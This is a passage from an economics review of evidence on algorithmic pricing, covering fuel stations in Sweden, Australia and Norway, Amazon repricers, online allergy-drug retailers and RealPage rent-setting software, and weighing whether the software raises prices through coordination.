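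The Swedish trial was also short. German margins took about a year to rise, but only one of the eight Swedish stations used AI for longer than that within the data. At 286 price changes a month, that station would have made about 5,400 changes in 19 months, while the simulated programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle.

Another difficulty is that the comparison stations may not have been charging competitive prices. *Competition in the road fuel sector* (Lundvall and Lindborg Lewis, 2024), a report by the Swedish Competition Authority, describes how the largest chains published recommended prices on their websites. Circle K usually changed its price first, and Preem and OKQ8 followed within an hour. Pump prices moved to the new level, then fell gradually, at speeds that varied by town. The authority was concerned that publishing these prices helped the chains coordinate, and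 the three chains agreed to stop doing so for private customers by February 2025. If prices were already above the competitive level, software that undercut them would reduce margins, even if two such programs might later learn to coordinate.

It is also unclear whether the AI set all the prices. Two of the stations, more than an hour's drive apart, sometimes raised prices sharply at the same time, which Friberg suggests may reflect human intervention. The trial is evidence that AI pricing at a single station need not raise margins, but it cannot show what happens when two competitors both use it.

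### Rule-based software and manual pricing in Sweden

Rule-based software was much more common. It was used by three of the four chains, two of which had the same supplier, and the fourth set prices manually. Most of the software was in place before the data begin, so Friberg could not compare margins before and after adoption. He instead compared 19 markets where two stations had no other competitor within ten minutes' drive.

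| Pricing at the two stations | Price changes per month | Median time to follow a cut | Median time to follow an increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software from different suppliers | 12 | 40 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Software from the same supplier | 18 | 95 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Software at one, manual at the other | 25 | 163 minutes | 86 minutes |

Stations followed price cuts faster when both stations in a pair used software. Average response times ranged from 284 minutes when the two stations used software from different suppliers to 458 minutes when one station set prices manually. Average response times to price increases did not clearly differ, because some responses took very long even with software.

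A faster response to price cuts makes coordination easier to sustain. But the last row of the table is based on only 96 monthly observations over 32 months, or about three markets, so local peculiarities could explain much of the difference. Friberg also did not estimate whether faster responses led to higher margins.

Stations with the same provider responded to price cuts more slowly than stations with different providers, and their prices were no more predictable. The comparison therefore does not support the idea that a common provider helps competitors follow each other's prices.

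In Sweden, unlike in Germany, someone usually has to read a competitor's price sign and enter the price into the pricing software. A public price-comparison service could remove this step, but Lundvall and Lindborg Lewis warn that it could also make price cuts less attractive, especially if more companies adopt AI. The authority decided not to propose such a service for now.

### Perth: three and a half years of price leadership

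People can also learn to coordinate by watching each other's prices. Byrne and de Roos (2019), in *Learning to Coordinate*, studied 1.6 million daily prices from 687 stations in Perth, Western Australia, between 2001 and 2015. The state government requires each station to submit its price for the next day by 2 p.m. and to keep that price for 24 hours. Retailers therefore set prices simultaneously but can see everyone's prices afterwards.

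Prices in Perth followed a cycle, jumping by about 11 cents per litre and then falling slightly each day until the next jump. In April 2009 BP, the largest retailer with about 22 percent of stations, began raising its prices every Wednesday. Its competitors followed on Thursday. In August Caltex delayed its increases until Friday and the others did the same, which left BP 10 to 15 percent more expensive for two days every week. BP waited four months before moving to Friday too, and the cycle became unstable.

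In March 2010, BP skipped its usual Wednesday increase and raised prices at 38 stations on Thursday. The following week, Caltex, Woolworths and Coles also raised theirs on Thursday, while some BP stations went back to leading on Wednesday. Over the next two years, BP occasionally tested whether the others would raise prices without its lead. In the first test, about ten weeks later, Woolworths and Coles waited until Friday. In the next two, they raised prices on Thursday. After three more tests, BP stopped leading in August 2012, and the large chains continued to raise their prices together every Thursday.

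The retailers also settled on cutting prices by exactly 2 cents a day for the rest of the week, so the Thursday price determined the whole week's prices. A margin of 16 cents on Thursday falls to 14, 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4 cents over the following days, for an average of 10 cents across the week. Raising the Thursday margin by a cent raises the margin on each of the other days by a cent too. BP gradually increased the margin on its Wednesday price jumps from 14.2 cents in March 2010 to 17 cents in July 2012, and its competitors matched its prices.

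The average margin in Perth rose from 4.85 cents before March 2010 to 10.01 cents afterwards, though part of this rise happened across Australia. Compared with other Australian cities, Perth's margin rose by 3.49 cents, or 64 percent, but the baseline for this estimate includes the unstable months just before the rise. The estimate fell to 2.40 cents when Byrne and de Roos left out the weeks in which the cycle had collapsed, and to 1 cent, or 19 percent, when they used data going back to 2003. Weighting by the volume sold on each day of the week gives 2.66 cents, so the gain was not limited to days when few people bought petrol.

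Byrne and de Roos cannot rule out that the companies also talked to each other, but BP's tests make more sense if it didn't know how the others would respond. The process took about 1,200 daily prices per station, far fewer than the simulated programs need.

### Norway: from one price jump a week to two

Perth's retailers had help from a government website that showed every price. Norwegian stations did not have to report their prices and could change them at any time. *Coordination and price leadership in an unregulated environment* (Tveito, 2019) uses prices and sales volumes for almost every Norwegian station from 2004 to 2017. Four national chains sold more than 90 percent of the petrol.

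In early 2004 the chains raised prices once a week, but the day varied and so did the chain that moved first. On 26 April the largest chain began to lead an increase every Monday, and from the first week the others followed within hours. Tveito found no substantial effect on margins, though only 16 weeks of data precede the change. An earlier study by Foros and Steen found a large increase, but it used driver-reported prices and did not weight them by sales. Regular price jumps may help drivers plan to buy on cheap days, and an unweighted average would miss that shift in purchases.

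In April 2004, the largest chain also tried to introduce a second weekly price jump, on Thursdays, but no other chain followed its first attempt. Regular Thursday increases mostly succeeded for a few months in 2005, until hurricanes in the United States disrupted wholesale prices. Between October 2005 and June 2007, at least one chain attempted a second jump in half of all weeks, and 58 percent of attempts failed because at least one competitor did not follow. After one chain began leading most attempts, the failure rate fell to 38 percent.

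The second jump finally became routine in March 2009. A few months earlier, one chain had taken over 90 stations from another, raising its market share from about 23 to 29 percent. The chain then began to lead a price increase every Thursday, and the others followed. The Thursday increases continued almost without exception for more than eight years, although another chain took over the lead in 2014. Tveito thinks the first chain's greater size probably made it more willing and able to lead.

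Margins weighted by sales volume rose by 8 to 18 percent compared with the earlier period, when second jumps were irregular and often failed. The full effect of going from one jump a week to two was probably larger, because the earlier period already included some second jumps. During that period, the leader lost about 0.6 percent of its market share, but could earn a 41 percent higher margin for the rest of the week if the others followed. Despite this favourable trade-off, the chains took almost five years after their first attempt at a second jump to make it routine.

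### Melbourne: bargaining through a price-sharing platform

The Melbourne retailers had detailed price data that drivers could not see. They subscribed to Informed Sources, a platform that shared its subscribers' station prices, updated every 15 or 30 minutes, according to the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals*.

Byrne (2026), in *Negotiating Coordination*, describes a transition that took five years, including three years of unresolved bargaining. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, an account of a talk by Byrne, gives more detail on the study, which covers 2007 to 2013. At first, the retailers raised prices every Wednesday. BP and Coles led, and Woolworths could win customers by waiting a few hours before following. When Woolworths waited too long, the dominant retailer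 let the price cycle collapse, in one case charging less than wholesale cost for four weeks. Byrne interprets these price wars partly as a message that the delay was unacceptable.

The dispute led to 18 months of instability, during which the day of the price increase drifted from Wednesday to the following Monday. Eventually the leading retailer began to raise prices at a few stations first and waited for competitors to match before continuing over several days. Sales-weighted margins ended about 30 percent higher than at the start of the study.

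That figure may overstate the effect of coordination, because the Perth study shows that margins were growing nationally over part of the same period. But if Melbourne was among the cities Byrne and de Roos compared with Perth, coordination between Melbourne's retailers would have made the increase in Perth look smaller than it was.

Staff rather than automated systems set the Melbourne prices, and they repeatedly made mistakes as they tried to infer competitors' intentions from prices alone. Byrne attributes the length of the dispute to the bargaining over a few hours' delay. He thinks Perth's retailers reached a stable arrangement sooner because they could set only one price a day, which left no room for such bargaining. Australia's competition regulator took Informed Sources to court in 2014 and settled in December 2015, when Coles left the platform. Byrne, de Roos and Marx disclose that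 Byrne worked for the regulator on the case.

### Human coordination as a benchmark

The estimated gains are 8 to 18 percent in Norway, about 30 percent in Melbourne, and 19 to 64 percent in Perth. The German estimates, about 15 percent on average and 38 percent where both stations in a two-station market adopted the software, fall within this range, so their size does not show that the software achieved something people could not. However, economists chose to study these three markets because retailers there succeeded in changing how they set prices. The gains therefore show what people can achieve rather than what German managers would have achieved without software.

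The German delay of about a year is not distinctive either, since Perth's margins began to rise in March 2010, eleven months after BP started its Wednesday increases. However, the retailers needed another two and a half years to coordinate without BP's lead.

How competitors respond to a price increase is more informative. In all three markets, coordination depended on one retailer raising its price and others following. In Germany, stations in postcodes with two adopters became faster at following cuts but no faster at following increases. That looks more like software that matches price cuts than like the price leadership seen in Perth or Norway. The two could also be combined if people at headquarters decided when to raise prices and software at the stations limited the cuts that followed. Perth's 2-cent rule limited cuts without any learning, and a programmer could easily write it into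 a rule-based algorithm.

Human coordination can also distort estimates of what software does. Suppose a Norwegian chain had installed pricing software in early 2009. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the 8 to 18 percent rise that followed the new Thursday increases would have looked like an effect of the software. Comparing the chain with other Norwegian stations would have removed most of this error, because every chain took part in the increases. But Norwegian prices rose and fell more at stations with strong local competition, so those stations probably gained more from the second weekly increase. If they had also been the first to get software, part of that gain would still have looked like an effect of the software. In Germany, the stations that adopted pricing software did have slightly more competitors nearby than other stations.

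## Repricing software in online shops

Online marketplaces offer better evidence than fuel stations, where economists rarely know what software a station uses. One economist obtained records from a pricing software company that show when each seller switched the software on and which rule it followed. Others opened their own seller accounts and tested the software directly.

### How a repricer works

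On Amazon, all sellers of the same product share one page. Amazon picks one of their offers as the featured offer, also called the Buy Box, and a shopper who clicks "Buy Now" buys from that seller. *Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024) cites an estimate that more than 80 percent of Amazon's transactions involve the featured offer. Amazon does not disclose how it chooses, but a low price matters a great deal. Other factors count too. In testimony that appears in *Steering in One Click*, Amazon's former chief executive Jeff Bezos told Congress that he thought the Buy Box favoured products eligible for Prime, Amazon's delivery service.

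A repricer automates the competition for this position. Suppose an item costs a seller $12, including Amazon's fees. The seller sets its repricer to stay one cent below the cheapest rival, with a minimum of $14 and a maximum of $20. When a rival drops to $17.50, Amazon notifies the software company within seconds, and the repricer lowers the seller's price to $17.49. If the repricer can no longer undercut without going below $14, it either keeps the price at $14 or raises it back to $20, whichever the seller chose.

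Most repricers appear to follow fixed rules. Of the 185 repricers from 130 companies that Calzolari and Hanspach examined, 55 percent are advertised as using AI, but only 27 percent as learning by themselves. Both figures are probably too high because they come from marketing material. The survey counts products rather than users, so it doesn't measure how many sellers use each type. But Amazon's free repricer uses fixed rules, and small sellers have good reason to prefer them because a learning program can lose money while it tries out prices.

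### Amazon: prices fall at first

Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* uses records from a repricing company that serves Amazon sellers. The records contain 1.3 billion notifications about roughly 860,000 products from August 2018 to March 2020. Cuts made up 78 percent of price changes, and the median change was two cents.

An event study lined up sellers by the date they started using a repricer and compared prices before and after that date. Sellers that started using one lowered their prices by 16.93 percent, and market prices fell by 9.67 percent.

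As with the fuel stations, adoption may coincide with other changes. A seller might buy a repricer to clear old stock, but it would have cut its prices anyway. Musolff also made a narrower comparison that largely avoids this problem. Sellers sign up with the company and switch on the repricer in separate steps, and some delayed the second step or took it for only some products. Other changes are unlikely to have happened on the exact day a seller switched on the repricer. When sellers did so, their prices dropped abruptly by about 5 percent, while the price of the featured offer barely moved. This is convincing evidence that the software lowered prices, but the drop is less than a third of the event-study estimate of 16.93 percent, so the full estimate is less certain.

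The sellers' profits rose at first because lower prices won them the featured position more often, but returned to their old level after about six weeks. Undercutting works well against sellers who rarely change their prices, but two repricers that undercut each other soon drive their prices down to their minimums.

### Raising prices so that rivals follow

Repricing companies responded with a feature called resetting, which regularly raises a seller's price in the hope that rivals will follow. Musolff models how this can work with two sellers who have no costs and take turns setting a price in whole dollars. At a price of p dollars, shoppers buy 20 − p units in total, all from the cheaper seller. If the sellers always undercut each other, the price falls to zero.

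Now suppose seller A always undercuts by $1. Seller B does the same, but resets its price to $16 whenever undercutting would take it down to $4.

1. A is charging $5, so B resets to $16. B sells nothing during this turn, while A sells 15 units and earns $75.
2. A's rule keeps it $1 below B, so A jumps to $15. It sells 5 units and earns $75 again.
3. B undercuts to $14, sells 6 units and earns $84. A then goes to $13 and earns $91.
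4. The price continues to fall by $1 a turn until A is back at $5 and B resets again.

The cycle takes 12 turns, in which A earns $605 and B earns $460. Together they average $88.75 per turn, compared with $100 at the monopoly price of $10. B would earn more if A bore the cost of the resets, but it still earns far more than it would in a price war.

Musolff found a price cycle of this kind on a running shoe's page, where Amazon itself competed with a seller that used a repricer. Both prices fell in small steps until Amazon raised its own, and the other seller soon followed. Each cycle lasted about 100 minutes and moved prices by only 10 cents. After costs and fees, the other seller kept 35 percent of the price, or about $34 a pair, even though Amazon sold the same shoe.

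The repricing company's system sometimes failed to carry out scheduled resets because it was overloaded, mainly by activity on unrelated products. Musolff used these failures to test whether rivals generally follow a reset, comparing days with and without a completed reset for 831 products. On days with a reset, the resetting seller's price was 7.7 percent higher, its competitors' prices 1.2 percent higher, and the price of the featured offer 1.9 percent higher.

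These are short-run effects. When a seller adopted a resetting strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, competitors' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4 percent. This estimate is less certain because sellers choose where to use resets. If they start using resets after a price war, prices might have partly recovered anyway.

At least one repricing company advertised that raising prices overnight, when few people buy, could help push up prices across all competitors. In Musolff's data, sellers with day-long price cycles reset their prices almost exclusively between 1 and 9 a.m., Chicago time.

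Musolff calls the result tacit collusion. The resetting seller raises its price because it expects its rival to follow. This is coordination, but without the punishment that Harrington's definition requires, because a resetting rule cannot punish a rival that prices below the intended cycle. If both sellers use such rules in the model, each can gain by staying below the other's range, and the price falls to cost.

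This limits how far resetting can raise prices across a marketplace. Suppose sellers meet in random pairs, and a share γ of them undercut while the rest reset. Only mixed pairs coordinate, and they form with probability 2γ(1 − γ), which is at most one half. Even if mixed pairs reached the monopoly price on average, the average price across all pairs would be at most halfway between cost and the monopoly price. In Musolff's simulation, about 79 percent of sellers eventually undercut, so under the same assumption the average price would be about a third of the way from cost to the monopoly price. He expects cycling and prices to increase if the available software stays the same, but cycling was relatively rare in his data, even among products with at least one repricer.

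### Allergy drugs: fast and slow retailers

Large online retailers can raise prices without resets if some of them react faster than others. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) give the example of a shopper who finds the same pack of the allergy drug Allegra for $17, $14 and $13 on three websites. All three prices could be above the competitive price, though the shopper will probably assume that $13 is competitive.

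For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy drugs from April 2018 to October 2019. The retailers were Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens, which the study labels A to E without revealing which is which. The last column of the table gives the study's estimate of how much higher each retailer's price was than if all five had set prices simultaneously.

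| Retailer | How often it can change prices | Price of identical products compared with A | Estimated effect of unequal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Within an hour | | +4.5% |
| B | Within an hour | +6.6% | +10.1% |
| C | Daily | +9.6% | +5.1% |
| D | Weekly | +28% | +1.9% |
| E | Weekly | +33% | +1.7% |

The fast retailers reacted to the slow ones. In the three days after D changed a product's price, A changed its own price for that product 13 percent more often than usual, and B did so 34 percent more often.

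In the earlier example from Friberg's market, both sellers charged more when one could react instantly, because the slower one knew its rival would follow a price increase. The effect is larger in a two-seller example from the study. Neither seller has costs, and the number of units each sells equals 1 minus its own price plus its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, both charge 1 and earn 1.

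If one seller can change its price only once a week while the other responds at once, the slow seller charges 1.50 and earns 1.125, and the fast one charges 1.25 and earns about 1.56, again without coordination.

Brown and MacKay estimate that differences in repricing speed raised average prices by 5.2 percent and the retailers' profits by 9.6 percent. If the same effect applied to all of these retailers' online personal care sales, about $6 billion a year, consumers would pay roughly $300 million more a year.

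The large price gaps in the table are weak evidence for this explanation, even though the slowest retailers charge the most. In the study's model, D and E would charge 32 and 36 percent more than A even if all five retailers set prices simultaneously, because their customers are less willing to switch. The 5.2 percent also depends on the model, which assumes that all five retailers have the same costs and uses Google searches to approximate their market shares.

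The model also assumes that fast retailers react before slow ones have made many sales. In the data, fast retailers took about two to three days to react. If the fast seller in the two-seller example needs three days of each week to respond and sales are spread evenly, the slow seller charges 1.24 instead of 1.50 and the fast one 1.12 instead of 1.25. The delay cuts the price increases by about half, so the study's estimate may be too high even if its explanation is right.

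### Why the effect differs between products

Repricers' effect on prices also depends on the number of competing sellers. In *Algorithms in the Marketplace*, Wieting and Sapi (2021; later version by Hanspach, Sapi and Wieting, 2024) analysed more than two months of prices for around 2,800 popular products on Bol.com, the largest online marketplace in the Netherlands and Belgium. The price of the featured offer was particularly high when two algorithms competed and the product had a medium number of sellers. When there were many sellers, algorithms lowered the price.

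Algorithms also lowered prices when a product had only one seller, and so no rival to coordinate or compete with. Wieting and Sapi attribute this to the difficulty of managing many products by hand. A manager may leave a price too high for months, while software corrects it. Part of the fall in prices on Amazon may have the same cause.

The high prices with two algorithms are consistent with coordination but do not establish it. Calzolari and Hanspach point out that the study had no information about what kind of algorithms the sellers used, and that simple rules can produce the pricing patterns it found. Sellers also decide which products to automate. If they prefer products with wide margins, the products with two algorithms will more often be ones that were already expensive.

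Zhao and Berman also found, in data from Amazon, that greater use of algorithms goes with lower prices where shoppers have high search costs, meaning that comparing offers takes them a lot of time or effort. They suggest that this is because sellers bid for prominent places in Amazon's search results. If their algorithms learn to coordinate on lower bids, sellers spend less on advertising and can charge shoppers less. But the link between algorithms and lower prices is only an association, and sellers that use algorithms may differ in other ways, such as by being larger and having lower costs.

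### A commercial repricer in a field experiment

None of these studies controlled which software a seller used. Bramante (2024), in *Essays in Applied Microeconomics*, describes an experiment, run with Calvano, Calzolari and Schaefer, that did. The researchers opened two seller accounts on an online marketplace, stocked them with the same cheap product and used different programs to compete for the featured position. One program, a commercial repricer that its supplier advertised as AI, was set to maximise profit. The researchers wrote the others.

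The researchers tested the programs against a simple rule that always undercut the cheapest rival. Prices on the marketplace typically changed every five or ten minutes, and both sellers' changes usually took effect together. A program could therefore beat this opponent by predicting its next price cut and making a slightly larger one. The programs could charge between 2.00 and 2.65, and the researchers instructed the tested programs to return to the maximum after reaching the minimum. Each test lasted about a day and a half.

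| Program | Opponent | Share of time as the featured offer |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that cuts its price in advance | Simple undercutting rule | About 86.5% |
| Commercial AI repricer | Simple undercutting rule | Consistently below 50% |
| Researchers' learning program | Simple undercutting rule | Consistently above 50% and rising |
| Researchers' learning program | Commercial AI repricer | Consistently above 50% and rising |

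The learning program used EXP3, a method that more often chooses actions that have earned more in the past. It had only five options: match the lowest current price, or go two or four cents above or below it. Against the undercutting rule, it learned within about 430 price changes to undercut by four cents most of the time. It learned much faster than the programs in the simulations partly because it had few options and did not plan ahead, which is also why it learned to compete rather than coordinate.

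The commercial repricer's poor performance suggests that a product sold as AI may be less capable than a simple rule. However, the researchers tested only one commercial repricer on one product for a day and a half, which may not have been long enough for it to adapt. They also judged it by its share of the featured position, although it was supposed to maximise profit. A seller that resets its price can earn more while being featured less often. Bramante thinks it more likely that the repricer lacked sophistication, because it sometimes held or raised its price while its opponent kept undercutting it.

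The researchers also simulated a program that does take future profit into account. It learned the best long-run response to the undercutting rule, which typically involves returning to a high price before reaching the minimum. A program could therefore discover this resetting by itself. On Amazon, however, repricing companies built resetting into their products after simple undercutting had driven prices down, and sellers switched it on.

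## Rent-setting software in American apartments

Many landlords of large American apartment buildings use software that recommends rents, and competing landlords often buy it from the same company. Economists know which program each large management company used, and they have data on vacancies as well as rents. For German fuel stations, they knew neither which software each station used nor how much fuel it sold. Apartments are therefore the best-documented case of competitors sharing a software provider.

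### The software and its users

RealPage, a Texas company, sold a program called YieldStar that recommends a rent for each type of apartment and each lease length. YieldStar's main competitor was the Rainmaker Group's Lease Rent Options (LRO). In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) estimate that in 2016 YieldStar covered 17 percent of the apartments in their data and LRO covered 13 percent. After RealPage bought LRO in December 2017, its programs covered 31 percent of the apartments, and over 95 percent of landlords with pricing software were its customers.

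Managers can reject the software's recommendations, but they reportedly accept 80 to 90 percent of them. RealPage says its software starts with a building's own vacancies and demand, then uses anonymised rent data from many sources to estimate how strongly renters react to changes in rent.

If the software estimates how many tenants one building would lose by raising its rent alone, it will recommend roughly the competitive price. If it estimates how many tenants all its users would lose by raising rents together, it will recommend a higher price, because tenants would have fewer cheaper apartments to move to. Nobody outside RealPage knows which estimate the software makes.

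### Tracing adoption by hand

Calder-Wang and Kim used annual data on rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019 for about 37,000 buildings with 7.2 million apartments in 50 metropolitan areas. To find out who used pricing software, they started with surveys from an industry conference, which listed adopters from 2008 to 2011 on a now-archived website. They added press releases in which Rainmaker and RealPage announced new customers, then searched online for the remaining management companies. They assumed that companies kept using the software once they adopted it, which is reasonable because about 96.5 percent of RealPage's customers renewed each year.

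By this count, 2.42 million apartments in the data had pricing software in 2019. RealPage's published figures imply about 2.55 million in the same areas, so the count probably missed few adopters.

The results for the early years are less reliable because the data include only the company that managed each building in 2019. If a company that adopted YieldStar in 2010 took over a building in 2016, the researchers would count that building as an adopter six years too soon. Such errors make users and non-users look more alike, so they probably lead the researchers to underestimate the software's effect.

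### Why recessions are informative

Pricing software could change rents just by reacting faster to demand. Suppose two similar buildings, only one of which uses the software, both charge $1,500 a month when a recession begins. The manager without software keeps the old rent for months and loses tenants. The software detects the fall in demand and cuts the other building's rent to $1,440, which keeps more of its apartments occupied. Software that coordinated would instead keep rents up and leave more apartments empty.

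In a boom, a building that adjusts rents quickly raises its rent to $1,560, while a slower one stays at $1,500 and fills up. Buildings using software that coordinates rents would also charge more and have more empty apartments, so data from a boom can't show whether the software is coordinating rents or just responding faster to demand.

| Comparison | Faster reaction, recession | Faster reaction, boom | Coordination, at any time |
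|---|---|---|---|
| Users against non-users nearby | Lower rent, higher occupancy | Higher rent, lower occupancy | Same or higher rent, lower occupancy |
| Users, as more neighbours adopt | Both fall | Both rise | Rent rises, occupancy falls |

Calder-Wang and Kim compared users with non-users in the same metropolitan area and the same quarter of its rent range, using a version of difference-in-differences that allows for different adoption dates.

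| Year | Difference in rent | Difference in occupancy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | −0.9% | +0.3 |
| 2009 | −3.8% | +0.4 |
| 2010 | −0.7% | −0.2 |
| 2014 | +1.8% | −0.6 |
| 2015 | +2.7% | −0.7 |
| 2016 | +2.5% | −0.6 |

All the differences for 2014 to 2016 are statistically significant, but among the recession years only the 2009 rent cut is. Calder-Wang and Kim regard the recession results as strong evidence that the software reacts faster. The fall in rents supports this claim, but the rise in occupancy is much weaker evidence. A simpler comparison does find a significant rise in 2009, of about 0.3 percentage points. But when they used a management company's exposure to the software in other cities as an instrument, users had slightly lower occupancy in all three recession years, and the estimated rent cut in 2009 grew to an implausible 16 percent. Lower rents without fuller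 buildings could also mean that the recession hit the users' buildings harder, for instance because they were newer and more luxurious than others in the same rent range.

### Rents where neighbours use the same software

The second row of predictions can be used to look for coordination. As more of their neighbours adopt the software, users' rents should rise and their occupancy should fall if the software coordinates, whereas rents and occupancy should move in the same direction if it only reacts faster.

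Calder-Wang and Kim found the pattern expected under coordination. When YieldStar's share of the apartments in a census tract (a neighbourhood of a few thousand people) rose by 10 percentage points, YieldStar users there charged about 0.4 percent more and their occupancy was 0.4 percentage points lower. For LRO, the figures were 0.7 percent and 0.6 points. The share of neighbouring apartments using the other program made no significant difference.

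New construction might explain this. New buildings often come with pricing software, and a cluster of them could make a neighbourhood more expensive while drawing tenants away from older buildings. Stronger local demand would not explain it, since that would fill buildings as well as raise rents. The results for YieldStar are also somewhat fragile. Its effect on rents was no longer significant when the researchers measured its share by postcode, or when they compared only buildings in the same submarket, a district within a metropolitan area. LRO's effect remained significant in both cases.

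The 2017 merger put YieldStar and LRO users under one provider. If a common provider raises rents, they should have risen most in districts where both programs had been strong. The researchers found no such rise in the following year. They point out that RealPage kept the two programs and their databases separate, so the merger may have changed little in practice. They also acknowledge that the result is consistent with the software never having coordinated rents.

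### The conduct test

Rising costs could also produce higher rents and emptier buildings, so Calder-Wang and Kim used a conduct test to determine which assumption about the landlords' behaviour implies more believable costs. The test covered ten cities from 2009 to 2019.

1. Estimate demand. The researchers modelled how renters choose between buildings, given the rent, the size and age of the apartment, and the renter's income and family. On average, a building that raises its rent by 1 percent loses about 3.3 percent of its tenants. If all the large buildings in the data raised rents by 1 percent together, they would lose only 1.3 percent.
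2. Calculate the most profitable markup (rent minus the cost of letting one more apartment) under each assumption. A landlord who maximises its own profit counts every departing tenant as a loss. Landlords who maximise joint profit do not mind losing a tenant to another building with the same software, so they choose a larger markup.
3. Subtract each markup from the actual rent to get the cost that each assumption implies.
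4. Remove the part of the cost that the building itself and its occupancy explain. What remains should be unpredictable variation in costs.
5. Check this remainder against instruments, which here are things that affect a building's markup but not its costs. The researchers used measures of how closely competing buildings resemble it in age, quality and number of bedrooms. Under the right assumption, the remainder should have nothing to do with these measures.

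In a hypothetical example of the last step, building X has no similar building nearby that uses the same software, while building Y has one next door. X charges $1,510 and Y charges $1,500.

| | Markup if each maximises its own profit | Implied cost | Markup if they maximise joint profit | Implied cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, no similar user nearby | $500 | $1,010 | $510 | $1,000 |
| Y, similar user next door | $450 | $1,050 | $500 | $1,000 |

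If each landlord maximises its own profit, building Y's higher rent implies that it has higher costs than building X. A single pair like this would not be evidence of coordination. But if costs appeared to be $40 higher wherever a similar building with the same software stood nearby, that would be a strange coincidence. Landlords maximising joint profit would charge more in those places even if their costs were the same.

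The test compares how strongly the remaining costs correlate with the instruments under the joint-profit and separate-profit assumptions. A statistic above 1.96 significantly favours joint profit, and one below −1.96 significantly favours separate profits.

| Landlords tested | Period | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| LRO users | 2009–2017 | 2.21 |
| YieldStar users | 2009–2017 | 2.82 |
| Users of either program, after the merger | 2018–2019 | 1.48 |
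| Coordination between YieldStar and LRO users | 2009–2017 | 0.46 |

(The paper's text gives 2.67 and 2.93 for the first two statistics, which would not change the conclusion.) Joint profit maximization therefore fits better among users of the same software, but there is no significant evidence of coordination between users of different software. That second result is less certain than the 0.46 suggests, because the statistic was 1.92, just short of significance, assuming each group gave the other's profits only a tenth of the weight of its own.

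The test also does not establish that users of the same program fully maximise their joint profit. A model in which each user gives other users' profits a tenth of the weight of its own fits significantly better than one in which it gives them no weight. The test shows only which of two models fits better, and both can be wrong.

LRO's result is puzzling if rents are high because of pooled private data. According to the Justice Department's complaint, LRO did not need the same type or amount of private data from competitors as YieldStar did. Yet its users also appear to maximise joint profit, and their rents rose more as neighbours adopted. Perhaps using the same program is enough to keep rents high, even without much private data. But the test may also be picking up something else that users of the same program have in common.

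### What the higher markup costs renters

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that in 2019 joint profit maximisation raised the average markup by $24.90 a month per apartment, or 1.4 percent of the average rent of $1,798. RealPage's figures suggest that about 4.2 million apartments nationwide used its programs. At $24.90 each, the total is $105 million a month, as the paper reports, or $1.26 billion a year. The paper's annual total of about $1.5 billion is roughly a fifth too high.

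Calder-Wang and Kim presented a larger figure, $53 a month, in slides at a Federal Trade Commission conference in February 2026. In the paper, this is a hypothetical estimate that assumes the merged RealPage coordinated all users of both programs. The conduct test did not significantly favour that assumption, so $25 is the better estimate.

The $25 figure assumes that landlords using the software set rents to maximise their joint profits, and it would be much smaller if they gave each other's profits only a little weight. But it leaves out landlords without the software, who could also charge more once their competitors did.

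In December 2024, the White House's Council of Economic Advisers published a higher estimate of $70 a month, or 4 percent of rent, and $3.8 billion for all of 2023. It used averages for whole metropolitan areas to calculate what coordination would cost if it occurred. For evidence that coordination did occur, it relied on an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's work, so the two estimates are not independent evidence of coordination.

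### Costs that depend on the neighbours

The conduct test was meant to deal with correlated costs, but it works only if a building's costs are unrelated to how similar its competitors are. That assumption could fail if, for example, several new buildings open on the same few streets, compete for maintenance staff and push up everyone's wages. Costs would then be higher near similar buildings, and the test result could be misread as coordination. Calder-Wang and Kim control for each building's usual costs, which removes lasting differences between neighbourhoods but not changes of this kind.

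A landlord who lets an apartment today also bears a less visible cost, which is the lost chance to let it next month to someone who would pay more. This cost depends on how many similar apartments will be available then, so it is also related to the instruments. The researchers argue that their static model is a reasonable approximation because an extra day's vacancy matters little when leases last a year or two. This is probably true for most apartments, but the effect they are measuring is only 1.4 percent of rent, so a small error could matter.

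### Shared information without collusion

Pooled data may change the rents landlords set even if each landlord still maximises its own profit. Suppose a building lets its apartments unusually quickly in May. The manager can't tell from the building's own records whether demand has risen across the city or the building was lucky. If pooled data showed that every building was filling up, the manager would raise the rent further, expecting competitors to do the same. This can happen without any landlord fearing punishment by competitors.

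The effect can be large. In the two-firm market from Friberg's review, software that detected busy hours raised the competitive price in those hours from 4 kronor to 5. A researcher who studied only busy hours, and did not know the firms could detect them, might mistakenly attribute the extra krona to coordination. The same mistake might occur with the apartment data, because most of the years it covers followed the recession, when rents were generally rising.

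Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues are developing a test for this objection in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination* (2026). They look for every level of costs that could explain the observed rents if each landlord maximised its own profit in a single period, whatever each landlord knew or shared with the others. If only implausible costs fit, information sharing alone could not explain the rents, and the explanation would have to involve punishment over time. The abstract of their preliminary draft from January 2026 describes the method but gives no result for rents. For now, the original conduct test does not rule out information sharing as the explanation.

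### Full buildings

Doane, Froeb and colleagues, in *Apartment Competition and the RealPage Case*, argue that apartment landlords have little to gain from coordinating. Coordination normally removes a landlord's worry that tenants will move to a competitor if rents rise, but a competitor with no empty apartments can't take those tenants anyway. In February 2026, the average American apartment building was 94.3 percent full.

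*Algorithmic Pricing When Capacity Turns Over* (Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, 2026) models a rental market in which renters arrive at random and stay for uncertain periods. It compares landlords who know only their own occupancy, landlords who know everyone's, and landlords who maximise joint profit. In the model, the gain from maximising joint profit shrinks as buildings fill up. Sharing occupancy data increases competition, because landlords can cut rents when they know competitors have apartments to fill.

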